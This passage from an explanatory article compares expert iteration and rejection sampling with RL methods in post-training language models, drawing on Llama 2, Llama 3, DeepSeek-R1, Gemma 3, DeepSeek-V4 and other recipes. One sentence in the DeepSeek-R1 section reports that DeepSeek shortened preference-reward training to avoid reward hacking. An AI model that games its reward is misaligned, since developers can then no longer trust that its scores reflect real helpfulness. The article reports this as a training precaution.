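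Expert iteration also has an advantage when attempts are slow to evaluate. DeepSeek applied little large-scale RL to software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long. It proposed using rejection sampling on software engineering data or running evaluations in the background while RL continues.

Interruptions during sampling can bias either method toward short answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cluster where a more urgent job can stop a sampling job at any moment. If the system restarted unfinished answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to survive. With a 1% chance of interruption per 1,000 tokens, 99% of 1,000-token answers would finish on the first try, but only about 61% of 50,000-token answers would. The model would then learn to write shorter answers for reasons unrelated to the reward. To avoid this, DeepSeek's system saves every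 token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

### The cost of finding good settings

Developers usually train more than once, and expert iteration can reuse its samples in later attempts. Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each of 200 problems, 38,400 in all, and used them for all 27 tuning runs and the final runs. A search of the same size with GRPO would have required 518,400 new answers (27 runs of 19,200 each), because each setting produces a different policy that has to generate its own data.

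This saving is in addition to the greater stability that Mukobi and colleagues found in their tuning runs. The saving applies only to the first round, because later rounds sample from a model that depends on the settings of earlier ones.

RL settings also don't carry over reliably from one project to another. For R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, which let a token's probability grow to 11 times its old value before clipping took effect, compared with the usual 1.2 times. According to DeepSeek, a lower value cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

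Expert iteration also has sensitive settings. Touvron and colleagues found that preference training changed the best sampling temperature. After that training, the best value was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 answers per prompt. They concluded that developers have to readjust the temperature as the model changes.

### Making use of failed attempts

Discarding answers wastes more compute when each one is long. Long answers are common with agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running code. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains such agents to answer questions about weather data. Before training, 31.7% of the smaller model's attempts qualified for selection, compared with 55.0% for the larger, 27-billion-parameter model. The recipe then keeps at most two qualifying attempts per question, with priority given to those with fewer errors and steps.

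A failed attempt may still contain many good steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train on these steps in software tasks. A second language model judges each step of a failed attempt. The model being trained does not learn to produce the wrong steps, but they remain in the text it reads, so it can learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4%, and adding the good steps from failed attempts raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

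*WEFT* (2026) saves work earlier, during sampling, by dividing a long job into smaller tasks, checking each one, and repeating only a task that fails. Suppose a job has five tasks and the model has a 70% chance of completing each one. Starting over after every failure would take an average of 16.5 task attempts to complete the job, while repeating only the failed task would take 7.1. This requires a way to check each task, which many jobs lack.

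### Llama 2: selection first, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model on human preferences. It collected new comparisons every week or so and used them to improve the reward models. Until the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling. After that, it applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling, and then sampled again.

The third version improved overall but got worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing poems that rhyme. Up to that point, each version had learned only from answers sampled from the version just before it. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta says this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but it published no figures.

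A likely explanation is that Meta trained each new version from the base model, so it could inherit an ability only through the selected answers. If few of the second version's top answers were rhyming poems, the third version had few examples of rhyme to learn from. Havrilla and colleagues also restarted every round in their expert iteration, but they kept the solutions from all rounds.

Meta sampled answers only from its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller chat models on the same selected answers. It therefore didn't have to sample separately for each size, and the smaller models could learn from answers better than their own. But training the smaller models this way was not strictly expert iteration, because the answers came from a different model. Meta left the effects of this transfer for later study.

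Human judges compared the finished models with others on about 4,000 prompts, none of which were programming or reasoning tasks. Three judges rated each comparison. The largest Llama 2 chat model beat the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023 on 36% of prompts, tied on 31.5% and lost on 32.5%. These evaluations measure the effect of the whole training process, so they can't show how much PPO added. After the third version, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, which suggests that selection had produced much of the improvement. However, Meta acknowledges that those reward models may favour its own model.

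### Llama 3: selection and DPO

For Llama 3, Meta kept rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human preferences, new fine-tuning data and answers generated by the latest models. People compared answers from two different models and sometimes edited the better one to improve it.

The reward model learned from all the preferences collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. A reward model can benefit from many kinds of good and bad answers. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so old pairs would teach the policy to choose between answers it may no longer give.

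According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so the reduction was substantial. DPO needs no reward model, value network or sampling during the training step itself. Meta's choice is evidence about what worked in its own pipeline, where new rounds kept the data fairly fresh, but RL could still have been useful elsewhere.

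### DeepSeek-R1: RL on both sides of selection

DeepSeek began with a model called R1-Zero, which it trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, using only checks on the correctness and format of answers. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1 itself went through four stages:

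1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Train it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Sample answers from the resulting model, select good ones and use them for fine-tuning, together with data for other tasks.
4. Run RL again, on both reasoning problems and general requests.

The third stage used about 800,000 examples, according to Lambert, of which roughly three quarters were reasoning problems. DeepSeek published scores after each stage:

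| Test | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, chat (win rate, %) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
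| C-Eval, knowledge in Chinese (%) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The first RL stage improved reasoning but hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. Selection and fine-tuning then greatly improved code editing and brought smaller gains elsewhere, but the C-Eval score fell by 5.5 points. DeepSeek attributes the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval to the added code engineering and non-reasoning data, so the table doesn't show the effect of selection alone. The second RL stage brought the largest improvement in chat and restored the C-Eval score.

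This last stage is the closest to RLHF, but DeepSeek used the reward models for general requests in only the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, provided the preferences for the helpfulness reward by judging 66,000 pairs of answers. In its first RL stage, the company also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

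DeepSeek also used R1 to train several smaller models, much as Meta had done with its 70-billion-parameter model. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed R1's recipe.

### Gemma 3: a method in between

Google's Gemma 3 is hard to classify as either RLHF or expert iteration. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training in two parts, distillation from a large instruction-tuned model and an RL phase based on improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP. BOND's updates are part imitation and part policy gradient. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models to make the reward more reliable, and WARP similarly merges the parameters of several policies.

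The rewards came from human feedback, code execution and mathematics problems with known answers. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on the MATH test, compared with 55.6% for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. Google doesn't explain how it changed BOND, how long the RL phase lasted or how much of the gain came from distillation. Gemma 3 is therefore an example of a released model trained with a version of BOND, but not evidence that the method beats ordinary RL.

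### Fine-tuning as preparation for RL

Training recipes from 2026 often start with fine-tuning on selected answers and then use RL. The main reason is that GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all fail. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a success. If fine-tuning raises the success rate to 10%, 81% of groups contain one.

*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) tested how much preparation before RL matters for a 4-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One agent started with 40 steps of fine-tuning on selected successes, and another with 40 steps of a warm-up that uses the model's own answers. After 100 further steps of GRPO, their success rates on familiar kinds of task were nearly the same, at 95.2% and 96.2%. But their average success rates over the GRPO phase were 71.0% and 89.4%,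 so the choice of warm-up mostly affected how quickly RL made progress in this test.

The selected answers often come from a stronger model, which makes the first step distillation and not expert iteration. *Marathoner* (2026) is an example. Its developers ran another company's model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 tasks in three different agent programs, kept 40,820 successful attempts and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B. The term "rejection sampling" covers all of the following:

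| Project | Model that wrote the selected answers | Model that learned from them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | Its own earlier versions | Llama 2, 70B |
| Llama 2, smaller sizes | Llama 2, 70B | Each smaller model |
| *Zephyrus-R1* | The model itself | The same model |
| *WEFT* | A teacher model | The model in training |
| *Marathoner* | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.5-9B |

A strong teacher model can supply solutions that the student would never have found, which neither expert iteration nor RL can do alone. So when a developer says it used rejection sampling, that is weak evidence about expert iteration unless the developer also names the model that wrote the answers.

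When every training prompt has a checkable answer, developers may leave out the reward model as well. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing verifiers over RLHF, where noise in the learned reward could dominate the training signal. One version of Mellum 2 answers directly and the other reasons first. Each was fine-tuned and then trained separately with a variant of GRPO.

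### Selection as a bridge between two RL stages

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent published in July, gives unusually detailed reasons for the order of its steps. The model interprets images for robots and plans their actions. Its training after pretraining ran as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on a broad set of tasks, including a few tens of thousands of written reasoning examples.
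2. Run GRPO with 16 answers per prompt to develop the reasoning.
3. Use the resulting model to write four answers to each of a large set of questions, and select about a million of them.
4. Go back to the pretrained model and fine-tune it on the selected answers, along with ordinary examples that have no written reasoning.
5. Train two copies of the result with GRPO on different kinds of task, and merge their parameters into one model.

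The reasoning examples in the first step only had to teach the format that RL would start from. RL then improved the reasoning itself, but Tencent considered it a compute-intensive way to extend that reasoning to many more questions. Sampling four answers per question took less compute. With four samples per question, a million selected answers require at least 250,000 questions.

The filter in the third step checked the final answer and used a language model to assess whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on the image. The developers also favoured questions on which the selected answers agreed, since a correct answer that appears only once is more likely to be a lucky guess. RL that rewards only the final answer lacks these checks, although a developer could add them to the reward.

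Tencent restarted from the pretrained model because continuing from the RL model would have carried over its narrow range of outputs. Llama 2 used a similar restart, but Tencent's mix included ordinary examples, from which the new model could learn abilities that the selected answers might not cover. The team ran this cycle only once and found that enough.

The last step addresses a conflict between rewards. Tasks such as pointing at an object earn partial credit for near misses and favour short, precise answers, while multiple-choice questions are marked right or wrong and tend to benefit from longer reasoning. Training a separate copy of the model on each group avoids a compromise between them. Tencent doesn't specify how it merged the two copies. Its benchmark comparisons with other models test only the finished system, so the reasons for each step are based on the developers' judgement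 rather than experimental results.

### DeepSeek-V4 replaces the last RL stage

For DeepSeek-V4 in 2026, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then combined more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed RL stage used for the previous version.

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own answers, and a specialist model supplies its own probabilities for each possible next token. Training reduces KL(π ‖ π_E), where π is the student and π_E is the specialist. Suppose the student splits its probability evenly between two possible next tokens and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, and training moves the student's probabilities at that position towards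 the specialist's.

A version that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote. In this example, its estimate would be −0.59 half the time and 1.61 the other half, which is right on average but very noisy. DeepSeek found that such noise often made training unstable, so it compared the full distributions.

The procedure shares features with both methods. As in RL, the student generates new answers during training and learns from bad ones as well as good ones. It also has a model to copy, as in imitation, so the mistaken tokens don't have to be identified from a single final score. But the specialists still get their abilities from RL, so distillation replaces RL only in the final step.

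DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the policy itself evaluates answers against written criteria, and RL trains it both to answer and to evaluate. The company reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek-V4's training is therefore related to RLHF but is no longer RLHF in the narrow sense.
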